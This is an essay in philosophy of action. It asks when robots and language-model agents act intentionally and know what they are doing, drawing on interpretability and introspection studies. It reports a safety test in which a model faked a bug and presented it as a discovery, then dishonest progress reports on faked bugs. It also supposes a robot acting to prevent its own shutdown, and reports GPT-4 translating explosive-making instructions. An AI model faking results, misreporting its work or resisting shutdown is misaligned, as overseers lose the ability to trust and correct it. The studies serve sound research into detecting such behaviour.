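In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if it is under the agent's guidance while it is happening. He thought causal theories would always face counterexamples, because they try to identify actions by their history. In one of his examples, a man at a party plans to spill his drink to signal his accomplices to begin a robbery, but the plan makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills.

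Guidance does not require constant correction. A driver coasting downhill who likes the car's speed and direction may never touch the controls, but is still guiding the car if ready to step in. The guidance must also be the agent's own. Our pupils widen as the light fades and would narrow again if it returned, but we are not guiding them, because a mechanism inside us controls their size.

Frankfurt applied the same distinction to animals. A spider walking along the ground is moving its legs. If a boy ties strings to them and pulls so that they move in the same pattern, the spider is no longer moving them. Spiders presumably don't act for reasons, so guidance can't be enough for intentional action as philosophers usually understand it. When a robot drops an object, it might be guiding its gripper as a spider guides its legs and still not be dropping the object on purpose.

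Frankfurt's account deals well with the climber. If his hold had loosened only halfway, nothing in him would have loosened it further. If the flask had stuck to one of the robot's fingers, nothing would have shaken it off. The pigs are a harder case, because the gunman guided his arm and finger but could not control what happened next. If the account required guidance all the way to the result, nobody could hit a bullseye intentionally, since a thrower cannot correct a dart after releasing it.

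### Whose guidance it is

Many causal theorists have responded by adding a feedback mechanism. They require the intention to sustain the movement as well as start it, while the mechanism compares the movement to the intention and corrects the movement when the two differ. The philosopher Denis Buehler objects in *Agential capacities* that thermostats and the hormone system contain feedback mechanisms too. Causal theorists have not explained why what such a mechanism does should ever count as guidance by the individual.

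Buehler attributes the guidance of an action to the executive system, which psychologists describe as a system for controlling other psychological processes. It has four functions. Switching activates what a task requires, and maintenance keeps the relevant information in working memory. Resource allocation strengthens the processes that matter for the task, and inhibition weakens those that would interfere.

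When a birder looks for a robin, her visual system gives each location in the scene a priority, and her attention moves to the location with the highest priority. A sudden bright light can draw her attention within about 120 milliseconds whatever she is looking for, while a shift that serves her goal takes about 300 milliseconds. Switching brings an image of a robin into working memory, and maintenance holds it there. If she also has a yellow warbler in mind, a yellow flower will gain priority, and inhibition has to reduce its influence.

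Distractions can interfere with this guidance without ending it. When people search for a green diamond among green circles, a single red diamond slows them down, and their eye movements often curve towards it before they correct course. Buehler still counts the search as guided because the goal is driving it. If something captures attention completely, the shift of attention is passive.

Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* conjectures, from evidence on primates, that in every agent some central structure coordinates the other parts when the agent guides what it does. In a jumping spider, such coordination would distinguish walking towards prey from the legs contracting on contact with a poison. The simulated robot that Garforth and colleagues tempted with food had a rudimentary system of this kind, formed by its working memory and modulator.

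Buehler sets aside the problem of deviance, which the account only partly solves. The climber's executive system does not regulate the loosening of his fingers, so that movement is not guided. But the same system may be keeping the thought of letting go in his working memory, and so adding to the nervousness that opens his hand. To exclude this case, the account must say that the system has to regulate the movement itself, and in the right way, which brings back Davidson's difficulty. The account explains whose guidance it is better than it explains what makes a causal chain deviant.

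### Success that the agent could repeat

In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd describes a poor batter who has never hit a home run, but who closes his eyes, swings and hits one by luck. The batter has done exactly what he intended, but he would probably fail if the ball came in slightly lower or his muscles were a little more tired. Shepherd measures control by how often an agent would succeed with the same intention across many such variations. If a darts player hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 cases and lands within five inches of it in 82, his degree of control is 0.11 for the first result and 0.82 for the second.

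Shepherd adds conditions for telling whether a single success was deviant. The behaviour must match the plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally does in such circumstances. The causal route that produced the behaviour must lead to that level of success often enough, and the plan must be among the causes.

On Shepherd's account, the climber lacks the required control because fright does not reliably open a hand. In slightly different circumstances, it might have made him grip harder. The gunman lacks it too, because a loud noise seldom causes pigs to kill the intended victim. The account covers both kinds of deviance and still allows for throwing a dart, since the thrower can reliably produce the dart's flight even though he cannot correct it.

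Shepherd's account also allows for rare successes. If an agent succeeds only 4% of the time, but by the same route it takes when it fails, Shepherd does not count the successes as deviant. So a robot that seldom reaches an object in a new position may still do so non-deviantly.

Shepherd thinks Wu's account of attention cannot explain how an agent guides an action while it unfolds. On Wu's account, an intention must direct an "appropriate" link between what the agent attends to and how it responds. But fright can disturb attention as easily as it disturbs a hand, and by calling the link "appropriate", Wu assumes that this has not happened.

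The robot with the flask is a harder case for Shepherd. If its power cuts out once in a thousand times, its success is deviant. But if every new goal cuts the power and the arm is always above the bin, the faulty route works every time. Shepherd accepts a similar result for an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce only random movements. Any movement will make the angel fall, so it falls whenever it intends to, and Shepherd calls this non-deviant.

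That seems too generous to the robot. It would also drop the flask if its goal were to hold on, and it would do nothing about a flask that stuck. Shepherd could include sticky flasks among the variations, which would lower the success rate, but then the result depends on which variations belong in the set. Shepherd wants the set to start from all the causally relevant features of the actual situation. This is difficult with people, but engineers can at least rerun a robot from the same state many times, changing one thing at a time, and Frankfurt's readiness to correct gives them a good idea of what to change.

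### A robot that detects when it is done

These accounts explain little about how a machine would start an action, keep it going and stop at the right point. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, built a simulated robot to show how a neural network could do this. They describe it using terms from the philosopher John Searle. A prior intention is a plan that is not yet driving movement. An intention-in-action drives the movement as it happens. Its condition of satisfaction is what has to come about for the intention to succeed.

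The robot was a vehicle with an arm and a camera, in a virtual world of tall paint buckets and small cubes that served as canvases. It learned which colour a given paint produces on a given canvas, and used this knowledge to produce a colour the researchers had set as its desire.

Each intention has a node, whose activity u changes over time. In simplified form, the equation is:

τ u̇ = −u + h + s + w σ(u)

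Here u̇ is the rate of change of u, and τ sets how slowly u changes. The resting level h is below zero, and s is the total input from other parts of the network. The function σ(u) is close to 0 when u is negative and close to 1 when it is positive, so the last term makes an active node excite itself with strength w. The intention is active when u is above zero.

Suppose h is −5 and w is 3. A node that is off settles at s − 5, so its input s must reach 5 to switch it on. Once on, it settles at s − 2 and stays on unless the input drops below 2. An input that varies between 3 and 6 will therefore switch the intention on but never off, so the robot keeps its intention despite small fluctuations in its sensor readings.

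The network stores the content of an intention, such as the place to drive to, in a field of many points. Nearby points excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so one peak of activity can suppress competing peaks.

In one run, the robot needed yellow paint. Its intention to locate a yellow bucket activated an intention to recall where one was. The intention to locate also sent input to an intention to drive, but another node blocked driving until recall succeeded. The robot had previously seen a purple bucket, a purple canvas, a yellow canvas and a yellow bucket. The cues "yellow" and "tall" each matched two of these objects, but only the yellow bucket matched both, so the robot recalled its position. This met the condition for successful recall and unblocked driving.

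The drive intention now held the target position as a peak, and the robot set off. The intention also sent the predicted end position to a separate field that detects matches, but this input alone was too weak to produce a peak there. When the robot stopped, it registered its new position, which matched the prediction. Together, the two inputs crossed the threshold and activated the condition-of-satisfaction node, which inhibited the drive intention. With the numbers above, inhibition of 4 would reduce an input of 5 to 1, and the intention would switch off. The condition node then lost its input and switched off too, leaving the robot ready for its next action.

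Some intentions also have a condition of dissatisfaction, which ends them when they fail. In a longer run, the robot had collected its paint but could not recall a canvas of the right colour. After about 22 seconds, this failure ended the attempt and started a search. The first object of the right colour was a bucket, so the robot rejected it and searched again until it found a canvas and painted it. In another simulation, a blue cube turned purple as the robot sprayed it. The robot detected the change, which ended the spraying and then the whole intention to paint.

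The robot can carry out a sequence of actions of varying length, stop each one when it succeeds and recover from some failures. But the evidence is a few example runs in a toy world, and Tekülve and Schöner report no success rate across varied conditions, which Shepherd's measure requires. The robot never decides which colour it wants, and they describe its goals as "entirely trivial and static" and their treatment of prior intentions as rudimentary.

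It also has no secure protection against deviance. Its condition for driving is met whenever the predicted and registered positions match, regardless of how the robot got there. The condition for painting is slightly better, because the robot looks for a change that coincides with its own spraying. But if another robot painted the cube at that moment, the first would presumably register the success as its own. For Searle, an intention is satisfied only if it brings about the result itself, and timing is weak evidence of that.

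### Prediction during the movement

This robot does little of its checking during an action, as driving also shows. The network calculates the speed and duration of a drive from the distance to be covered, and the robot does not use its position sensor until it stops. If someone pushed the robot off course halfway, its registered position would not change until it had stopped.

Human movement relies on more frequent comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential model in which the motor system uses a copy of each command to predict how the body will move. The system compares this prediction with the intended movement and with feedback from the senses. When someone reaches for a mug, the first comparison can reveal that a command will send the hand too far left, and the second can reveal that something has knocked the arm. The system can use both to adjust the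 movement before it ends.

A comparison of this kind could have caught the fault in the gripper. The controller had sent no command to open the fingers, so it would have predicted that they would stay closed, while a sensor would have detected them opening. The robot could then have registered both that the flask was in the bin and that the robot itself had not put it there. But the comparison detects faults that arise between command and movement, and deviance can begin earlier. If the fault had produced a genuine command to open the fingers, the prediction would have matched the feedback.

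Correcting a movement more precisely also does not make the guidance more the agent's own. Buehler attributes the detailed calculations about fingers and wrists to the motor system, not the person. But people can influence how closely they control a movement. *Flexible Occurrent Control* describes someone reaching for the lid of a jam jar, first using a rough estimate from the corner of her eye and then looking straight at it. Looking gives her motor system better information to correct the reach, and she can often choose whether to look.

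### Agents that check and retry

A language model agent that repairs software works more like the painting robot than like an arm. It edits a file, runs a test, reads the error message and edits the file again. The feedback arrives between its tool calls. If a call deletes a file, the agent cannot correct the deletion while it is happening, but it can guide the larger repair.

Passing the test serves as a condition of satisfaction, but it can happen by accident. Suppose an agent wants to fix a function that returns the wrong dates. Its edit has no effect on the function, but saving the file triggers an automatic update of a date library that removes the bug. The tests pass and the agent stops. It edited the file intentionally, if it does anything intentionally, but it fixed the bug by accident, much as the gunman killed his victim. Undoing the edit and running the tests again would expose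 the accident. An agent that did this unprompted would be checking how the bug was fixed as well as whether it was fixed.

Often a separate program runs the tests after each attempt and sends the model back to work until they pass. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in which the feedback that controls a person's movement runs through someone else's brain. Bishop answered that the feedback mechanism must connect to the person's own "central" states. Buehler objects that Bishop never specifies which states are central, and proposes using the executive system to identify them.

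On that approach, whether the correction is the agent's own depends on how the agent uses the result. If the checker reports only that the third test failed, and the model uses this to find the mistake and choose a new edit in light of its task, the correction is largely the agent's own. People also use outside information to guide their actions, as a dancer does with a mirror. If the checker rewrites the code or specifies every change, the case is closer to that of the boy with the strings.

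Many checkers fall in between. A checker that rejects every faulty attempt and makes the model try again at random could eventually produce a working program, even if the model never used the reasons for rejection. The combined system would be reliable by Shepherd's measure, but the model would not be guiding its attempts towards success. Counting the checker as part of the agent would raise the separate question of where the agent's boundary lies.

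Engineers could test what the model itself contributes by changing what the checker reports. If the model makes better corrections after a detailed error message than after the word "failed", it is using the feedback to guide its work. They could also switch the checker off without warning. Frankfurt's coasting driver guides the car by being ready to intervene, and an agent that starts running its own tests when the reports stop shows some of that readiness.

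## Knowing what one is doing

People can usually say what they are doing without observing themselves. A man sawing a plank, for example, doesn't have to watch his arms first. Anscombe thought that such practical knowledge was essential to acting intentionally. A coding agent may have to read its own log to find out that it was attempting a repair, just as it can run a test to find out whether the repair worked.

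In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective's list needs correcting. If the man's own list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, changing the word on the list would be absurd, because the mistake was in what he did. She thought that people's knowledge of their own intentional actions is like the shopper's list. It helps to bring the action about, and she described it, in a phrase from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands".

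An agent that rereads its log to infer what it was doing learns about its action by observation, like the detective in Anscombe's example who follows a shopper and records what he buys. To have practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, the agent would need an account of its action that did not come from inspecting its output, and the state underlying that account would have to help produce the action.

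Davidson objected that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are doing so. In his example, a man writes heavily on the top sheet of a stack, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He can't see the lower sheets and doubts that the pressure reaches the last one. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally, but while writing he didn't know or even believe that he was making ten.

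Some of Anscombe's followers reply that the man can check the stack and start again if the tenth copy is faint. He can be making ten copies before it is certain that there will be ten, just as someone can be baking a cake that may yet burn. This reply is weaker if he has only one attempt. Kieran Setiya has suggested a looser requirement. The man meets it because he knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and that is how he is making the copies. This standard seems reasonable for machines too. A robot may be unsure whether its gripper has closed around a can and still know, in this sense, that it is reaching for one.

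### Kenneth Parks and the absent-minded driver

Practical knowledge differs from conscious experience. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to be in some state) from access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action). Practical knowledge requires access consciousness. The man with the saw must be able to say what he is doing, and to stop if he learns that the plank is Smith's. Whether sawing also feels like something to him is a separate question.

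Bello and Bridewell discuss a case in which access seems to have been missing. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up in the night, drove to his in-laws' house, stabbed his mother-in-law to death and drove to a police station, where he said he had killed someone. His defence was that he had been asleep throughout. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Bello and Bridewell point out that standard definitions of an agent in AI cannot distinguish Parks from a man who does the same things awake. Both find their way by car, look for a knife and use it. But Parks was unaware of his actions and so could not veto them. Bello and Bridewell suggest that purely informational awareness would distinguish the two men, if it let an agent deliberate about its actions and norms. They do not claim that this awareness would feel like anything.

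Parks did not act intentionally by Anscombe's test, because his answer to her question "Why?" would be "I was not aware I was doing that". The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the courts had to decide whether he had acted voluntarily, and nobody measured what information was available to him that night. He was also driving to a house he knew, so some of what looked like pursuit of a goal may have been habit. The case still suggests that a person can carry out a long and organised sequence of actions without knowing what they are doing.

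One reply is that much skilled human action is unattended too. A driver deep in conversation changes gear without noticing. In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people reached for a target that sometimes moved after they had started, and shouted when they noticed. Their hands began to correct course more than 300 milliseconds before they shouted. In a later experiment, Laure Pisella and colleagues told people to stop if the target moved, and for about 200 milliseconds their hands followed it anyway. If unattended actions like these can be intentional, it is unclear why a lack of awareness should count against calling what Parks did, or what a machine does, intentional.

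The driver, however, can answer at once if a passenger asks where they are going, and can brake if the passenger shouts. The driver knows about the journey without knowing about each gear change, much as the man with the carbon paper knows he is pressing hard. Parks presumably could not have given such an answer or stopped himself. So practical knowledge requires the agent to have some description of the action available when needed, but not to attend to it all the time. One could test a machine for this by interrupting it, asking what it is doing, and finding out where its answer comes from.

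### A word the model did not choose

Language models answer such questions fluently, but they may only be extrapolating from human writing, as with the anxiety questionnaire. Lindsey (2025) addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by altering the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and checking whether their answers changed to match.

A user can write part of a model's reply, and the model then treats that text as something it has already said. In one experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically replied that it was an accident.

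The model could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely response, as the detective might, or by using a record of what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it talked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the planted answer, and the model often accepted "bread" as its own word.

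Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern later, when the model was asked whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. The visible text was the same in every version, so the change in the answer must have come through the model's internal state. This meets the requirement that the model's account not come from inspecting its output.

Whether the state was an intention is less clear. Because the system draws each word from the model's own prediction, an expectation of saying a word and an intention to say it would usually coincide, and this experiment can't separate them. In people the two can differ, since someone may expect to stammer without intending to. Lindsey suggests that a circuit checks how likely an output was, given the model's earlier activity. Such a circuit would help a model predict text and notice words that a user had planted.

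The model also invented reasons for saying "bread" after it had accepted the word. People do this too. In a 2005 study of "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. A model that invents reasons may therefore still have practical knowledge, but its explanations are poor evidence of why it acted.

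### Noticing and controlling an internal state

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model could notice an altered state without a planted word to judge. Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might have been injected and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one.

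The injections did not simply make the model more likely to say yes, because they had no such effect on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But the model's ability to notice an injection depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed one.

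Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is several narrow mechanisms, such as one that detects unusual activity, rather than a general ability to inspect thoughts. The disowned-word experiment worked best slightly over halfway through the model's layers, and the injected-thought experiment about two-thirds of the way through, which also suggests separate mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall. Anthropic has since replaced them with much stronger models, which may do better, although among the other models tested, performance at detecting injected thoughts did not closely follow general ability.

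Lindsey also tested whether models could control an internal state. The model had to write out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while *not* thinking about it. Lindsey measured how closely the model's activity resembled its pattern for "aquariums". The resemblance was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums, but it stayed above the baseline for unrelated words even when the model was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the pattern faded to its baseline level by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on the sentence.

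This is evidence of control, but not necessarily of knowledge. Part of a network may mark a word as worth attending to because an instruction mentions it favorably, and other parts may then carry the word forward. Lindsey suspects this mechanism developed to handle instructions to *talk* about a topic, and says it may involve no introspection.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model can report. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes without awareness, and that information becomes accessible when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many of them at once.

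Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a model's activity would affect what it says now or later. The effect on a single prompt can be misleading. If someone has asked for a capital city, a state that stands for Italy may make the model say "Rome". Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts, which leaves the words that a state generally disposes the model to say. In outline:

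lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the model's activity at one layer and one position in the text, and J is a table of the average effects of that activity on the final layer. "Norm" rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens might be "orange", "lemon" and "fruit".

Gurnee and colleagues call the states that the lens picks out the J-space. Typically about 25 of its directions are active at once. These account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that component with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".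 They then split each concept's pattern into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it, and made similar swaps with each part at equal strength. Swapping the part inside put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

The researchers also repeated the test of holding a concept in mind. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the list in several layers, along with words such as "thinking" and "focused". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first, then "seven" in later layers. A concept appeared less often when they told a model to ignore it than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. People have similar trouble when they try not to think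 of a white bear.

In a further test, the model was told not to think about each of 40 concepts, and the concept nearly always appeared anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, the figures for "damn" and the "fail" words were 30% and 17%. It looks like the model was registering that it had failed at what it was trying to do, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest this only tentatively. The instruction itself might have produced these words, whether or not the model failed to follow it.

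### Whether the report and the action share a cause

A shopper's list guides the shopping, but for some tasks the states a model reports from don't control what it does. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

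Similarly, a model continuing a text with regular line breaks put its own breaks in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers appeared there only when someone asked how long a line was or set a task that required the count. The model therefore resembles a driver who changes gear without noticing, except that a driver's actions seldom conflict with the driver's account of them.

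Suppressing the J-space as a whole had similarly selective effects. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest components, not counting those for words the model was about to say. The model still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression, and it became much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance in mathematics fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

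In other tasks, the J-space did control the action. Swapping a planned rhyme changed the words leading up to it. In another experiment, the model had to choose A or B after learning whether its last choice had made it "happy" or "sad". The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the choice, and swapping them reversed the choice. These states come closer to Anscombe's idea because they represent what the model is about to do and help cause it.

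The J-space can also contain a description of an action under way. After failing to find a bug in some software during a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote that it would "add" the bug, before any such word appeared in its text. A single transcript can't show whether this state influenced what the model did.

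A training experiment provides better evidence of influence. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted thousands of unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the answers. They then tested it on 27 cases in which an agent had faked a bug and had to write a progress report. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Suppressing the components for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but made no difference to the untrained model. Training the model in what to say about its conduct therefore changed that conduct, through states that the lens can read.

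Those words mostly name principles, though, rather than the action itself. In a more direct test, researchers would interrupt an agent while it was inserting a fake bug, ask what it was doing, and repeat the run with "fake" suppressed. If both the answer and the action changed, the same state would support the answer and help produce the action. If only the answer changed, the agent would be more like the detective.

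A state can also be present in a model without reaching its answer. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin a reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the planted choice. Lindsey's models disowned a planted word when asked about it. Unless asked, a model may continue with an action that part of its activity marks as a mistake, so its silence is not a sign that it meant to act that way.

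### Replication, and what remains open about experience

Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the workspace study. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects their separate responses. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what this model reported, and the tests of holding a concept in mind were moderately successful. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the attempt or to Qwen's lesser ability. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no firm view on whether it amounts to a global workspace.

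Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long also accept that some of the models' representations are accessible for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream. Representations useful for arithmetic, for instance, might become accessible through one mechanism and those useful for fiction through another, and the lens would pick out both because both affect later words. The lack of a unified stream would not rule out practical knowledge, since an agent could know what it was doing through a narrow mechanism, as long as that mechanism connected its report to its action.

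A workspace would matter more to the question of experience, but the commentators disagree about how much. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, hold that information becomes conscious by entering the workspace and that nothing more is needed. They think Claude has many of the ingredients, but note that it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and little activity of its own when nobody is prompting it. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain. Workspace theory was designed to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it may leave out conditions that every living human brain meets, such as being made of living cells.

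The models' own descriptions of experience don't settle this. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, the models' accounts of their stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical. Their descriptions of other people became flat in the same way, including one of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The suppression had removed a way of writing about anyone's experience, so the flat accounts don't show that the models had lost something like experience themselves.

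## Testing for intention from behaviour

A model's account of what it is doing can be wrong, and many machines can't give one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer a system's intentions from its behaviour, especially from how its behaviour changes when its situation changes.

### Outcomes that would happen anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, a gardener waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow whatever she did, she would have no reason to water them. The definition covers the intention with which someone acts, not intentions for the future.

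Suppose the gardener values growth at 10 and the effort of watering at −1. Watering gives her 9 and not watering gives her 0, so she waters. If the plants would grow anyway, watering would still give her 9, but not watering would give her 10, so she would stop. This means she waters to make them grow. Watering also attracts slugs, which she doesn't mind. If the slugs would come anyway, watering would still give her 9 and not watering would give her 0, so she would keep watering. She therefore doesn't intend to attract slugs.

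In simplified notation, the condition is:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as π would make it]

Here π is what the agent does, π̂ is an alternative, U is the total value to the agent, and Y is the outcome in question. The condition holds for growth (9 ≤ 10) but not for slugs (9 ≤ 0).

Ward and colleagues also draw such situations as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to something the agent values. An arrow runs from watering to the slugs, but none runs from the slugs to anything the gardener cares about. Such a path is not enough to establish intention, however. If the slugs eat leaves, a loss of 2 to her, the path exists and watering gives her 7. If the slugs were certain to come, she would still water, because not watering would give her −2.

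The definition counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already supplied them. For the same reason, it may intend to stop people from switching it off before it has finished. Foreseen side effects don't count, although the law sometimes treats them as indirectly intended. If someone blows up a plane for the insurance money, the passengers' deaths are not intended under this definition, because the bomber would go ahead even if the passengers were going to die anyway.

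People often have more than one reason for what they do. Suppose the gardener enjoys watering, so that the activity itself is worth 2 to her instead of −1. She now gets 12 from watering, and if the plants would grow anyway she gets only 10 from stopping. An experimenter who guaranteed only the growth would see her carry on and wrongly conclude that she doesn't intend the growth. Ward and colleagues avoid this error by considering outcomes together. The gardener would have no reason to water if she could have both the growth and the pleasure without it, but guaranteeing only one of them wouldn't be enough to make her stop, so she intends both.

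An agent's intentions depend on what it believes about the world. If the gardener believes that talking to her plants makes them grow, she talks to them with the intention of making them grow, even if it does nothing. The definition also starts from a choice the agent has made, so it can't settle Davidson's example of the climber, who never chose to loosen his hold.

### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

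Experimenters seldom know what a machine values or believes. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition of intention, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. Psychologists do something similar when they give a rat its food whether or not it presses the lever. The behavioural definition agrees with the one based on values and beliefs if the agent does what is best for itself after every such change, and drops its original action when an alternative is equally good.

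Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to the published CoinRun results. The agent that ignored coins when they were moved kept running to the end even when the coin was right in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so it had not been running to the end in order to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so it counts as intending to get the coin. As with the gardener who enjoys watering, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Ward and colleagues accept this limitation because checking every combination of outcomes is not feasible.

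They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the model intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopping if the user mentioned a banana straight away but continuing if the user mentioned an apple. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it aimed for "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it.

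The method went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions as being for an explosive until the user named it, or the name may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful.

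As a control, the user could mention C-4 but say that they did not know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal was due to the name rather than the guarantee. The ambulance test needs a similar control, because news of an ambulance also changes what good medical advice would be. These tests are single conversations, so they show how to apply the definition more than what GPT-4 intended.

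### Systems that would adapt

Applying Ward and colleagues' test requires knowing which part of a situation makes the decisions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, try to identify that part by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock does not, even if it is exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

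Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to the left, its choice depended on the consequences of choosing each direction. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.

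Further experiments can separate ends from means. The experimenters could give the mouse cheese whichever square it reaches. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs such experiments on every variable in a situation and labels some as decisions and others as goals.

Their proof that the labels are correct relies on the strong assumptions that every agent knows about each change and makes the best possible choice after it. A mouse that had not noticed the cheese move would look like the rock. So a positive result is more informative than a negative one, as in the experiments on thirsty rats.

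A learned RL policy usually fails this test because it is fixed after training and won't change if its actions start to have different effects. But some networks can adapt with their weights frozen, such as the recurrent one that Jane Wang and colleagues trained. Language models can adapt in a similar way to new information in their input text, which is why Ward and colleagues treat GPT-4 as an agent.

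### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes or no of these tests with a number. They start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. A prediction needs some account of how an imperfect pursuer of the goal would act. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that nothing goes into the prediction except the goal and how well the system does at it. Their measure is:

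MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and U is the supposed goal. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available for it, and |D| is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies π′ just described. The measure is how much the prediction that best fits the system improves on random guessing.

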